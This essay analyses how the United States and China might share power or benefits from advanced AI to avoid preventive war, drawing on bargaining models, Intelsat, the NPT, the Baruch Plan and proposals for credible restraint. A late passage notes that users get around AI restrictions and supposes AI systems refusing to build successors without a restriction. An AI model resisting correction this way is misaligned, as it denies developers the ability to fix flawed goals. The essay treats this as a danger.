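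States have sometimes behaved this way. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul kept the navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. In 1988 Gorbachev announced a cut of 500,000 troops, which made a Soviet surprise attack in Europe almost impossible. Chadefaux thinks such restraint is more common than it looks, because states often decide against a build-up when they foresee how others will react, which leaves no record of a negotiation. That is plausible, but the lack of a record also makes the theory hard to test. He cites more systematic evidence from civil wars, where agreements that share or divide military power between former enemies improve the prospects for peace. But those groups had already fought each other, so they knew more about each other's strength than two nuclear powers in an AI race would.

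Some capabilities are hard to trade. No government can hand over its army's morale or experience, and the same is probably true of an AI research team's practical knowledge. Chadefaux argues that these capabilities mostly multiply material strength, so a state can still adjust its total power by changing the material part. For AI, that would mean limiting the compute available to the better researchers.

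A more serious difficulty is that the same resources often provide both benefits and power. Chadefaux doubts that China would reduce its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. AI is a particularly hard case because the same data centre can serve hospitals or weapons designers. When the same resource provides both benefits and power, he found that war can occur if the two states differ in how much they value the future. A declining state that cares about the future wants a large concession now, which an impatient rising state will not make. He suggests that a declining autocracy facing a rising democracy might be the most dangerous pairing. That would describe a China falling behind the United States in AI, but he admits that a government's patience is hard to observe.

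Concessions to one rival also weaken a state against others. An American government that limited its compute to reassure China would have less to use against Russia, and a Chinese government would have similar worries about India. Chadefaux showed that this can lead to war in a three-state model, though the model excludes alliances, which might change the result. A bargain between great powers can also harm third parties. When Russian victories over Turkey alarmed Austria after 1769, Russia helped to restore the balance by letting Austria annex part of Poland. The great powers avoided war with each other, but Poland had no say in the bargain.

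### Agreeing while the winner is uncertain

If neither state knows which will pull ahead, sharing power also insures each against losing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the United States and China would each prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. Once superintelligence exists, the winner no longer has any reason to share.

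The argument assumes that a state values its first gains more than its later ones. Suppose each side values a share *x* at √*x*, and the loser of the race gets nothing. With an even chance of taking everything, the race is worth 0.5 to each side, the same as a certain share of 25%. Both will therefore accept any split between 25–75 and 75–25. When the odds are 90 to 10, the leader demands at least 81% and the follower accepts as little as 1%, so the range of acceptable deals shrinks from 50 percentage points to 18. A follower that could still launch an attack would ask for more than 1%, because it would compare the offer with war as well as with losing the race.

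Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes the same case but assumes a stronger aversion to risk, with each doubling of resources worth the same amount. If the winner of the race gets 10,000 units and the loser keeps 1, a race at even odds is worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give each side 5,000. Both sides do better with an even split as long as the leader's chance of winning is below about 92%. That threshold falls to about 71% if value grows with the square root of resources.

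The case for an early deal depends heavily on how governments feel about risk. A government that valued every percentage point equally would gain nothing from insurance, and one that cared mainly about coming first would gain little from an even split. Fearon finds it implausible that leaders enjoy gambling, because most put the survival of their regime and territory above other goals. This is a reason to expect some aversion to risk, but it does not establish how much.

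Forethought argues that the expected gain from a deal shrinks as the two sides learn more about who is ahead, so they should agree as early as possible. But an early deal commits them before they understand what they are dividing or have had time to think about what they want. The two sides may also struggle to keep the deal, although according to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a rival is easier to reassure while it is still unsure whether the other side will gain a decisive advantage.

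Overconfidence can make agreement impossible. If each side believes it has a 90% chance of winning, then under the square-root assumption each demands 81%, and their demands add up to 162%. If both put their chances at 60%, each demands 36% and they can still reach a deal. With Forethought's numbers, they could agree even at 90% each, because each would settle for about 40%. Governments that greatly fear losing everything can therefore disagree a good deal about who is ahead and still reach a deal. However, an overconfident government might prefer to wait, because it expects events to confirm its view and its rival to accept less as a result.

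### An AI system with two owners

Two governments that disagree about the future might both like a contract that rewards whichever of them proves right. Critch and Russell (2017) showed in *Servant of Many Masters* that an efficient plan for a jointly owned AI system tends to include such a bet. A plan is efficient if no other plan would make one owner better off, by its own beliefs, without making the other worse off. Critch hoped that more attractive terms for joint ownership would lead rival nations to share a powerful system instead of racing to build their own.

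An efficient AI system can give each owner's interests a fixed weight if the owners have the same beliefs. If their beliefs differ, the system must multiply each owner's weight by the probability that owner assigned to what the system later observes. In Critch and Russell's example, Alice is 90% sure that a cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. If a robot will give the whole cake to whoever is right, each expects a value of 27, so both prefer this bet to an even split.

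Now suppose that two states own an AI system with equal weights. One is 90% confident that there will be a breakthrough in chip manufacturing, and the other gives it a 10% chance. If the breakthrough happens, their weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of 90 to 10. A second event to which they had assigned the same probabilities would make the ratio about 99 to 1.

The loser's share of the resources would be even smaller than its weight. If each state values a share *x* at √*x*, the efficient plan at weights of 90 to 10 gives the loser about 1.2%. Beforehand, each state would have valued this contract at about 0.91, compared with 0.71 for a fixed even split, because each expected to be right. An observer who gave the event a 50% chance would have valued the contract at only 0.55 for each state. The bet looks good to both states only because at least one of them is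 badly mistaken, and it brings back much of the all-or-nothing gamble that sharing was supposed to remove.

The losing state would probably reject the outcome if it still had a choice. Its 1.2% share is worth 0.11, while a war it has an even chance of winning is worth 0.20 after subtracting 0.3 for the damage of fighting. Critch and Russell recognise that their approach helps only if the owners remain willing to uphold the contract after the bet is settled. They leave to later research the case where owners keep some control over the system, but a government with data centres on its own territory would have such control.

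A guaranteed minimum would make the contract easier to keep. If each state were sure of at least 20% and bet only the rest, each would still value the contract at about 0.85 beforehand, and the loser's share would be worth 0.45, well above the value of fighting. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* recommends a similar safeguard, a cap on the fraction of future resources that anyone can stake. It also suggests a way to cancel deals that were clearly misconceived when the parties made them. But a government that had just lost its bet would have a strong incentive to claim that its deal had been misconceived.

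The mathematical result also requires each owner to know what the other believes and still see no reason to change its own beliefs. Rival governments have good reason to hide their forecasts of AI progress, and either might be able to influence the event they had bet on.

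## Proposed sharing agreements and their precedents

The published plans for sharing AI range from trading technology for restraint to building a single system together. Most give the United States and its allies the leading role and either offer China a smaller one or leave its role undecided. That makes them easier for Washington to accept. But a rival that expects to fall behind has a strong motive to attack, and a plan that offers it little won't weaken that motive much.

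| Design | Who joins | What they give up | What they get | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology for restraint | A leading state and a laggard | The laggard stops its own research; the leader shares older discoveries | The leader finishes first; the laggard receives technology | Each side for itself, and either can end the deal |
| A safety club backed by chip controls | The United States, its allies and most states that accept the rules | The freedom to build dangerous AI | Chips, AI services and aid | Members agree on standards and enforce them at home |
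| International benefit sharing | AI leaders and mostly poorer states | Leaders give money, access or computing power; recipients may accept conditions | Leaders gain support; recipients gain income or technology | Mainly the givers |
| A joint AI project | The United States, eight allies and later investors | Frontier training outside the project | Profits, chips and votes | The United States on ordinary matters, with its allies on major ones |
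| A one-month pause and convention | The United States and any state that also pauses | A month of frontier development | A say in new treaties | Probably the United States in the end |

### Technology in return for restraint

A leader in AI could share some of its discoveries with a laggard that agrees to stop pursuing the most powerful systems. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses this bargain as a game between two states. In each period, a state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery or an accident that harms both sides. Neither state knows how many discoveries it still needs to reach transformative AI, which ends the race and brings lasting gains to the winner and lasting harm to the loser.

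Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it shares an older one with the laggard, so the gap between the two states stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, both go back to racing. The leader is therefore sure to reach the breakthrough first, the laggard gets tested technology without paying for it, and both suffer fewer accidents.

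Whether the states accept these terms depends on how far ahead the leader is. In one worked case, the bargain holds only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one discovery, the laggard prefers to race. If it is three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it keeps its discoveries to itself. When Stafford and Trager reduced the harm from losing to a quarter, the bargain failed for every size of lead, because the leader no longer feared a race enough to share. A very large lead can still prevent a race if ordinary AI advances are worth little, since a distant laggard then has no reason to compete.

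Sharing technology can also work where payments fail. A laggard that accepts money falls further behind with every discovery the leader makes. Eventually it can no longer catch up, and the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the money and race. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the deal. For some parameter values in the model, the bargain survives even if one side cannot observe the other's research. For example, the leader might promise to share one discovery at fixed intervals, even though the laggard could not tell whether a missed delivery was due to cheating or bad luck.

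However, the leader still keeps the final discovery, and the laggard is worse off in every later period for having lost the race. The model also leaves out war. Receiving older technology would not give a government that feared conquest a secure share of what came after the breakthrough.

Stafford and Trager took the idea from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states without it. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between nuclear haves and have-nots, and American intelligence had estimated in 1958 that several of them could build a bomb within a decade. The superpowers then added a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise to pursue disarmament, with no deadline. In return, the other members agreed not to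 acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 have the ability to build them. Alliances that offered nuclear protection are part of the reason. The researcher Dane Swango denies that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was a trade of technology for restraint. He argues that the United States had made no commitment to help members and did help some non-members. Stafford and Trager reply that the non-nuclear states insisted on the promise of technology before they would sign. They add that most major suppliers made their help conditional on non-proliferation agreements after India's nuclear explosion in 1974. Several studies found that states receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to seek weapons, but one of them also found that joining the treaty made a weapons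 programme less likely.

The NPT is a better guide to relations between a great power and smaller states than to relations between two great powers. The United States and the Soviet Union kept adding warheads to their long-range missiles for most of the Cold War while the treaty was in force. China can develop advanced AI itself, as the Soviet Union could develop missiles, so it has much less reason than Egypt or Ukraine had to accept civilian technology in place of strategic power.

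### Access to chips and AI services

Because the United States and its allies control advanced chips, they can offer access to members of an agreement and withhold it from everyone else. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) shows how governments could use this control to support several arrangements, including an AI version of the NPT. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement based on that control. Its members would regulate dangerous AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems, and keep chips, cloud computing and high-risk models away from outsiders who might undercut the rules.

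An international body would negotiate the standards, but each government would enforce them in its own country, subject to inspections and reviews by other members. A government that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software. The threat is serious because, when O'Keefe wrote, the United States and its allies contributed more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made 90% of advanced AI chips.

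O'Keefe acknowledges that the scheme would be much weaker if China built an independent chip industry and stayed outside. He leaves open whether to admit China, but notes that Cold War agreements also crossed ideological lines. Excluding China could make war much more likely, because it would face a coalition organised to keep it behind, and fear of falling behind can make a preventive war attractive. As a member, it would receive chips and help to set the standards.

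Even a member might leave and take the shared chips and model weights with it. O'Keefe wants benefits that strengthen the recipient without helping it defect, but those aims conflict when the recipient is a rival. A benefit that the giver can switch off keeps the giver safe from the recipient but leaves the recipient with no protection from the giver.

The US government has already tried to ration access to chips by country. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described as an attempt to regulate sales of the most powerful chips worldwide, divided countries into three groups and placed almost no restrictions on a few close allies. The Trump administration moved to repeal it before it took effect in May 2025. Partners cannot rely much on access that the next president can withdraw.

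Access to American AI attracts governments that disagree about much else. According to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026), Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026. The essay presents this as a diplomatic breakthrough, but it is weak evidence about what China would accept, because neither Israel nor Qatar competes with the United States for leadership in AI.

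Most work on sharing AI's benefits is about poorer countries rather than rivals. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sharing the inputs to AI, such as data and computing power, from sharing access to finished systems or the money they earn. Leading states could make any of these conditional on meeting safety standards. Dennis and colleagues discuss rivals only briefly, suggesting that an extremely dominant United States might offer competitors restricted benefits to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests would survive. They expect this to be politically harder and less secure than sharing with other countries.

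The market does not provide that reassurance by default. In January 2025 the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all excluded both China and Russia from their services. The record of voluntary transfers is also discouraging. Only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the United Nations target for foreign aid in 2023. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and assigned any excess to a nonprofit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the cap. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that plans around promised benefits could end up more vulnerable than before if the giver withdraws them.

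Ronald Reagan's offer to share missile defences shows how a rival may respond to a promise of future technology. In 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme to stop nuclear missiles in flight. Soviet leaders feared that a working shield would let the United States attack without suffering retaliation. Reagan said he would share it, and repeated the offer to Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at their Reykjavik summit in October 1986. Gorbachev replied that he could not take the idea seriously, because the Americans would not even share oil equipment, machine tools or dairy equipment. Gorbachev wanted to confine the research to laboratories, Reagan refused, and the summit ended without a deal.

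Gorbachev judged Reagan's large promise about the future by the smaller decisions the United States was making at the time. China could reasonably doubt an American offer to share superintelligence on the same grounds while the United States withheld advanced chips. Modest transfers now might be more convincing than a promise of generous ones later. The year after Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to destroy their countries' intermediate-range missiles, which each side could begin doing at once and the other could verify.

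### A jointly owned AI project

States could also build advanced AI together and share control of it. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* argues for a shared programme under multilateral oversight because governments probably won't recognise the moment when AI becomes decisive until after it has passed. A state that cannot see that moment coming may attack early to avoid missing it. The essay does not say how members would divide control.

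Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is far more specific, though its author expects many of the details to be wrong. He calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that ran the first global system of communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later as an ordinary member, and the design leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make China more likely to join.

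Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, and the project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI. Non-members that also stopped training frontier models would receive part of the profits, access to some AI systems, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Non-members that continued would lose all AI-related trade.

Votes would be based on investment. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. The design reserves 10% for all countries that keep the rules and offers the last 23% to new investors, including companies, which would have no vote. Ordinary matters would need a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what principles it should follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds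 of the founders. The nine founders would together have at least 67% of the votes, so if they agreed, they could make major decisions even if every other country objected.

The design protects America's allies in several ways. Half of the project's computing capacity would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allowed it, six of the nine founders would also have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model weights. China would have none of these safeguards. It could buy chips and earn profits, but its votes would matter only when the founders disagreed. In the terms used earlier, this is power sharing among allies and mostly benefit sharing with China.

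#### The satellite precedent

The original Intelsat shows that such an arrangement can work among friendly states. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set it up in 1964 under temporary rules, which gave the United States 60.1% of the votes and guaranteed it at least 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision required a further 12.5% on top of the US share, so some European governments had to agree. For some of these decisions, including those on budgets and launches, this requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Japan and Australia together held 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such decisions but not block them indefinitely. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

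Intelsat's satellite system reached every inhabited region in time to broadcast the moon landing in 1969. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) cites Intelsat as proof that several countries can build a commercially and strategically important technology together. Intelsat's partners, however, were allies who had considered building a rival system and found that they lacked the technology. The Soviet Union launched its own, much smaller system in 1971, and armed forces kept separate satellites.

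The United States had accepted from the start that it would have to renegotiate. Permanent agreements took effect in 1973, capping its vote at 40% and transferring management from an American company to Intelsat itself. Its members controlled Intelsat until it was privatised in 2001. The AGI version would also begin with temporary rules, to be replaced within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. But the United States still needed its partners after it had satellites. If superintelligence ended that need, the partners might get very little from the later negotiation.

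#### The Baruch Plan

The Soviet Union had already rejected a plan for joint control of a decisive technology. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to a United Nations commission that an international authority should own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onward. The United States was then the only country with nuclear weapons. Under the plan, it would stop making them and give up its stock once the control system was working. No country could veto punishment for its own violations.

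Moscow wanted the opposite order, with nuclear weapons banned and existing ones destroyed before full controls took effect. It also refused to give up its veto. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet consent, the plan was never carried out, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Each side had asked the other to take the greater risk first. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and submit its nuclear programme to outside control while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what Moscow was doing. Intelsat for AGI would put China in much the same position as the Soviet Union under Baruch's plan, because China would have to stop frontier training and then trust an organisation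 whose other members could always outvote it. Smaller, simultaneous steps by both sides would reduce the risk, but a fast AI transition might leave little time for them.

### Fixed ratios of military strength

Rival great powers have sometimes divided military strength directly. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships to a ratio of roughly 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. They scrapped ships and largely stopped building new battleships for ten years. No higher authority enforced the limits, and any member could leave with two years' notice.

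Japan accepted a fleet 60% the size of America's partly because the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific. Without nearby bases, the larger American fleet would struggle to fight in Japanese waters. A state can therefore feel reasonably secure with less than parity if geography or technology favours defence. Japan had asked for 70%, but American codebreakers were reading its diplomatic messages and knew it would settle for less. The negotiations succeeded even though one side had much better information, but getting that information by spying was unlikely to build trust.

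The treaty held back competition in battleships for more than a decade. The navies competed instead in cruisers and other ships whose numbers it did not limit, until the London agreement of 1930 limited those too. Hamaguchi's government ratified that agreement shortly before the attempt on his life. Japanese nationalists resented their country's lower ratio. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and the limits expired two years later. Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in 1941.

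The United States and China could fix their shares of advanced chips in a similar way. They would then have a strong incentive to compete in whatever the treaty left out, such as better algorithms, as navies did with cruisers. A notice period would also protect them less than it protected navies. Two years gave other navies time to plan new ships, but if AI automated most research, the state that withdrew might gain a decisive lead in that time.

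### A pause and a convention

An agreement may come too early, when governments still doubt that AI will transform military power, or too late, when one of them no longer needs to bargain. The philosopher William MacAskill's plan for a global convention, which Forethought published in January 2026, is meant to bring governments together between those points. A panel of experts would use technical benchmarks and economic data to judge when AI was about to cause an explosion in technological progress, and would then announce it. The United States would promise beforehand to pause frontier AI development for a month once the panel made that announcement.

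Other countries could send delegates if they also verifiably paused and did not steal model weights or commit similar aggression. The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons of mass destruction, resources in space and other subjects that existing law hardly covers. MacAskill expects that the United States would probably still have the final say, because he doubts it would accept a more equal arrangement. But its rivals would have some leverage, because at that stage they could still threaten to steal weights, withhold essential equipment or even use nuclear weapons.

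A month is very short compared with the precedents. The Washington naval conference took about twelve weeks. The superpowers took about 18 months to turn their agreement on the core of the NPT into a final text, and Intelsat's members spent more than two years negotiating their permanent rules. MacAskill answers that governments could do most of the drafting beforehand, as often happens with national constitutions, and could extend the pause if necessary. AI systems might help them work faster.

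The plan could fail in several other ways. A month's pause would be too long for a leader whose advantage was only a few weeks, and it would give thieves more time to steal the leader's weights. If the panel spoke too early, governments that did not believe it might make generous promises they never expected to keep. The hardest problem is that soon after the convention, the United States might be strong enough to ignore whatever it had signed. MacAskill suggests the treaties could require all further development to happen in an international project, but this would bring back the problems of joint control. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Semafor reported on in 2026, also calls for a temporary pause, but one agreed between the United States and China.

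Elias Carayannis and John Draper have proposed a universal peace treaty, in which all states would renounce war, to reduce the risk that a state, or an AI system itself, uses superintelligence to wage war. But governments made similar promises in the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928 and the United Nations Charter of 1945, and wars of aggression followed both. The treaty would not shift power between states, and enforcement would still depend on the great powers, so a state with a decisive strategic advantage could easily break it.

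### Objections to sharing

Sharing AI could give dangerous capabilities to more actors, including terrorists, but the size of this risk depends on what states share. Payments spread very little capability, and access that the provider monitors can spread less than a copy of the weights. The leader in Stafford and Trager's model shares only technology it has already tested. The IAEA's advice on reactor safety suggests that sharing some knowledge can reduce accidents for everyone. But the safest things to share are also the easiest to take back, so they reassure a rival least. Split control of a single system may be the best compromise, because a partner that holds part of the key to the weights can block their use without having a copy.

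Many people would also object to strengthening an authoritarian government. Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies because it expects them to compromise more readily and to insist on checks against one another, but it lists China's likely absence as a disadvantage that could lead to racing or conflict. A peace agreement has to include the government that might otherwise fight, even if that government is authoritarian. The objection is stronger against giving such a government powerful general-purpose AI, which it could use to control its own population, than against protecting its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which does much less to help it rule at home.

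An American president might ask why the United States should give up a lead it could keep. Forethought thinks a joint project could extend the lead by combining several countries' money, talent and chip supplies. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader shares older technology but makes certain of reaching the breakthrough first. However, a leader that is too far ahead will often refuse to share. Stafford and Trager argue that the nuclear powers made concessions because several other states were close to getting a bomb. Fear of attack would give a leader another reason to share, which the model leaves out. But a government that felt safe both from attack and from being overtaken would probably refuse.

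A small group of founders can agree quickly, but it leaves out most of the world. Forethought admits that the founding group it proposes is unrepresentative and unjust. Its plan would divide half of a 10% reserve equally among about 190 countries, giving each less than 0.03% of the project. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, note that rivalry between the United States and China already influences how AI's benefits spread. Intelsat is a precedent for a partial solution, since it started with a small group and later created an assembly in which each country had one vote. O'Keefe would involve recipient countries in the design from the beginning. Few of these countries could start a great-power war, but any left out would have little reason to help enforce the agreement.

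Finally, governments would be making promises about technology that private companies own. The governments that signed the 1922 naval treaty owned the battleships they agreed to scrap, whereas a frontier AI developer has shareholders and may have legal duties to them. Stafford and Trager reply that governments can restrict exports or, in an emergency, nationalise a technology. O'Keefe even thinks his scheme would work best with private developers, because states may find their own AI projects harder to regulate than private ones.

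Intelsat faced this problem too. In 1962, Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to represent the United States and work with other countries on a global satellite system. Telecommunications carriers and the general public each owned half of its shares, and the president appointed three of its 15 directors. Because COMSAT was new, Congress could write its purpose into law before it had any investors. Today's AI developers already have investors, customers and models, so a government would have to pass laws binding them before it could be confident of keeping its side of a treaty.

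## Making a promise of restraint believable

Laws can bind AI developers, but a rival also has to believe that the government itself will keep its word once it is much stronger. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Liam Patell and Oliver Guest ask how the United States could make a credible promise of restraint, which they define as a policy of not using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten other states' survival. Restraint requires the stronger state to give up less than power sharing does, because the state keeps its lead and loses only the option of destroying or subjugating its rivals. Patell and Guest argue that keeping that option is not worth a higher risk of preventive war.

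The promise would have to come from the government, even though private companies build the systems. The US armed forces already buy AI from several of those companies, and foreign observers do not always distinguish the companies from the government. Chinese military researchers who discussed AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power.

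### Why power makes promises harder to believe

As a state grows more powerful, it gains more from breaking a promise, and other states become less able to punish it. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A deposit of 100 billion dollars would be a serious guarantee today, but it might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had multiplied many times over. Good behaviour by the United States now, while other states can still hurt it, is also weak evidence of how it would act if they couldn't.

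A government may also change its mind, or voters may replace it. This is called the type shift problem, because game theorists use "type" for a player's hidden characteristics, in this case how much a state would want to exploit its advantage. A president could make the promise sincerely and leave office long before anyone tested it. A decisive strategic advantage would also give a leader more power than any leader has ever held, and a rival might expect that power to corrupt even someone who seems moderate today.

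Patell and Guest calculate how much risk of later aggression a rival would accept. Let *c* be what the rival loses by starting a war, and *V* what it loses if the stronger state later conquers it, both compared with a peace in which the promise holds. The rival keeps the peace only if it thinks the chance that the stronger state will turn aggressive is at most *c*/*V*. For example, if it would lose 30 by starting a war and 100 by being conquered, it will accept a risk of up to 30%.

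### Four kinds of costly signal

The usual way to make a promise more believable is to attach a cost to it. The political scientist Kai Quek distinguishes four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when the state bears the cost and whether it can avoid it.

| Signal | When the state pays | Possible example | Does it discourage breaking the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that voters and allies would punish it for breaking | Yes, if the penalty exceeds the gain |
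| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money already spent on making AI systems respect other states' sovereignty | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Yearly funding for the same work | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps the promise | A deposit held by a third party | Yes, if the deposit exceeds the gain |

To compare them, Patell and Guest use a game with two states. One is on course for a decisive strategic advantage and may be restrained or aggressive. It chooses a signal, and its rival, which doesn't know which type it faces, decides whether to start a preventive war. If there is no war, the first state gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Only an aggressive state would profit from doing so.

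Sunk costs fail in this game because an aggressive state has more to gain from avoiding war than a restrained one. Suppose either kind of state would lose 30 in a war, and an aggressive state would gain 50 from dominance. A restrained state would pay up to 30 to prevent the war, but an aggressive state would pay up to 80, because it would avoid the war and go on to dominate. It would therefore match any payment a restrained state was willing to make, and the rival would learn nothing. The payment also has no effect on what the aggressive state does later, since the money is gone either way. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

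This result assumes that both types of government dislike war equally. A restrained government that minded war much more could in principle make a sacrifice that an aggressive one would refuse. But in this example, the restrained government's losses from war would have to be more than 80 instead of 30, which is a very large difference to expect between two governments of the same country.

Tying hands can work because the state is penalized only if it breaks its promise. With a penalty above 50, even an aggressive state would do better by keeping its word, so the rival would not need to know which type it faced. The signal would reveal the state's type only in the unusual case where an aggressive state feared leaving its advantage unused more than it feared war. If the penalty were also above 80, that state would refuse to tie its hands and accept immediate war, so the rival would learn its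 type but war would not be avoided.

It is hard to see where such a large penalty would come from. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. A state that no longer needed other governments would have little reason to fear their threats. Takei (2025) concluded from a survey experiment that the risk of reputational damage can make assurances credible, but states with overwhelming power may care much less about their reputation. Some penalty would probably remain, because a country might prefer being admired and prosperous to ruling as a tyrant, but Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough.

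Nuclear weapons might supply the missing penalty for breaking the promise. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), James Fearon argues that even a state with AGI could not rely on destroying a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in one strike. It could not test such an operation in realistic conditions, and the rival could use decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. If he is right, breaking the promise would remain extremely dangerous, and the rival would need to rely on the promise much less. However, this would do little to reassure a rival that believed its deterrent was about to fail.

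A reducible cost is one that a state incurs up front and can recover later if it acts as it signaled, so the signal does not depend on anyone's willingness to punish the state. Quek's example is a government that shows it is ready to fight by building bomb shelters, then recovers part of the expense through lower losses if it goes to war. Patell and Guest reverse the idea, so that the state makes a deposit and recovers it by staying peaceful. In the numerical example, the deposit would have to be worth more than 50 and keep that value after AI had transformed the economy.

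### Making abuse impossible

A state could try to make itself incapable of conquest, instead of making conquest less attractive. Patell and Guest call such an action a foreclosure guarantee. A complete guarantee would overcome both obstacles, because the size of the temptation and the character of future leaders would no longer matter.

An AI developer could provide such a guarantee by removing from its systems the capabilities needed for conquest, such as designing superweapons or conducting devastating cyberattacks. These capabilities may develop as systems become more capable in general, so the developer would have to suppress them deliberately. Alternatively, it could train systems that have these capabilities but refuse to use them for conquest, no matter who gives the order.

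Developers cannot yet do either of these reliably. Users keep getting AI systems to do things that developers tried to prevent, and anyone who has the model weights can cheaply train the refusals away. A rival would also have to confirm that the United States had no unrestricted systems in secret data centres. Even a system that refused all military work might make scientific discoveries that somebody else could turn into a weapon. Preventing that could mean blocking a lot of useful research.

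A restricted system might also help to build an unrestricted successor. One possible solution is for each system to refuse to work on a successor unless it will have the same restriction. That would be very difficult to achieve, and it would also be dangerous. It could prevent developers from correcting mistakes in an AI system's goals, and a government could use the same method to make bad principles permanent.

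### What the United States could do now

Patell and Guest accept that any measure available in the near future would probably be inadequate alone, so they suggest combining several, starting with diplomacy. Regular talks could give a rival some evidence of American intentions and draw attention to benefits that both countries would share, such as new treatments for disease. Talks would also help Washington find out whether its promises were having any effect, and repeated assurances might ease worries that it would later change its mind. But assurances are easy to give insincerely, and a government may not discover that its rival remains unconvinced until an attack is close.

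The government could also get developers to write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. The United States has already made similar pledges in the United Nations Charter and the Shanghai Communiqué with China. Official procedures could limit access to any version of the system without the rule and require a public process for changing the rule. However, training does not always produce the behavior a specification describes, and a future government could train the rule away. Patell and Guest still see some value in the procedures, which would make abandoning the promise slower and more embarrassing.

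New weapons designed with AI would probably fall under Special Access Programs, the Pentagon's rules for its most sensitive secrets. The defence secretary can now waive normal reporting and tell only a few members and staff of the relevant congressional committees about a programme. Congress could forbid these waivers for AI-derived weapons, and the Pentagon could declare that it would use such weapons only in response to aggression. These steps could alarm a rival by suggesting that the weapons were nearly ready. Patell and Guest think the benefit probably outweighs that risk, since a change in reporting rules is only weak evidence of a decisive weapon. The rule change would also be only weak evidence of restraint, because members of Congress would not be free to tell Beijing what they had learned.

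War-powers reform would make it harder for a president acting alone to exploit an advantage. Presidents have sometimes used limited force without asking Congress first, then reported it within 48 hours and ended hostilities within 60 days, as the War Powers Resolution requires. Government lawyers have also read the rules narrowly, arguing that the 2011 air strikes in Libya did not amount to "hostilities" and that the 2018 strikes in Syria were not war in the constitutional sense. A new law could require the president to consult Congress before a first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation.

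Such a law would need careful wording. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers and be over in hours. A president could also order a covert operation and delay telling the intelligence committees, because current law requires late notice to be "timely" but sets no deadline. Congress could set one, but it did not pass the war-powers bills introduced in 2014, 2021 and 2023. Even a strong law would restrain a president only if Congress itself opposed the attack.

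Washington could appoint military and political leaders with a record of respecting other states' sovereignty. But foreign governments might not notice, and those leaders might behave differently once they had overwhelming power, or lose their jobs.

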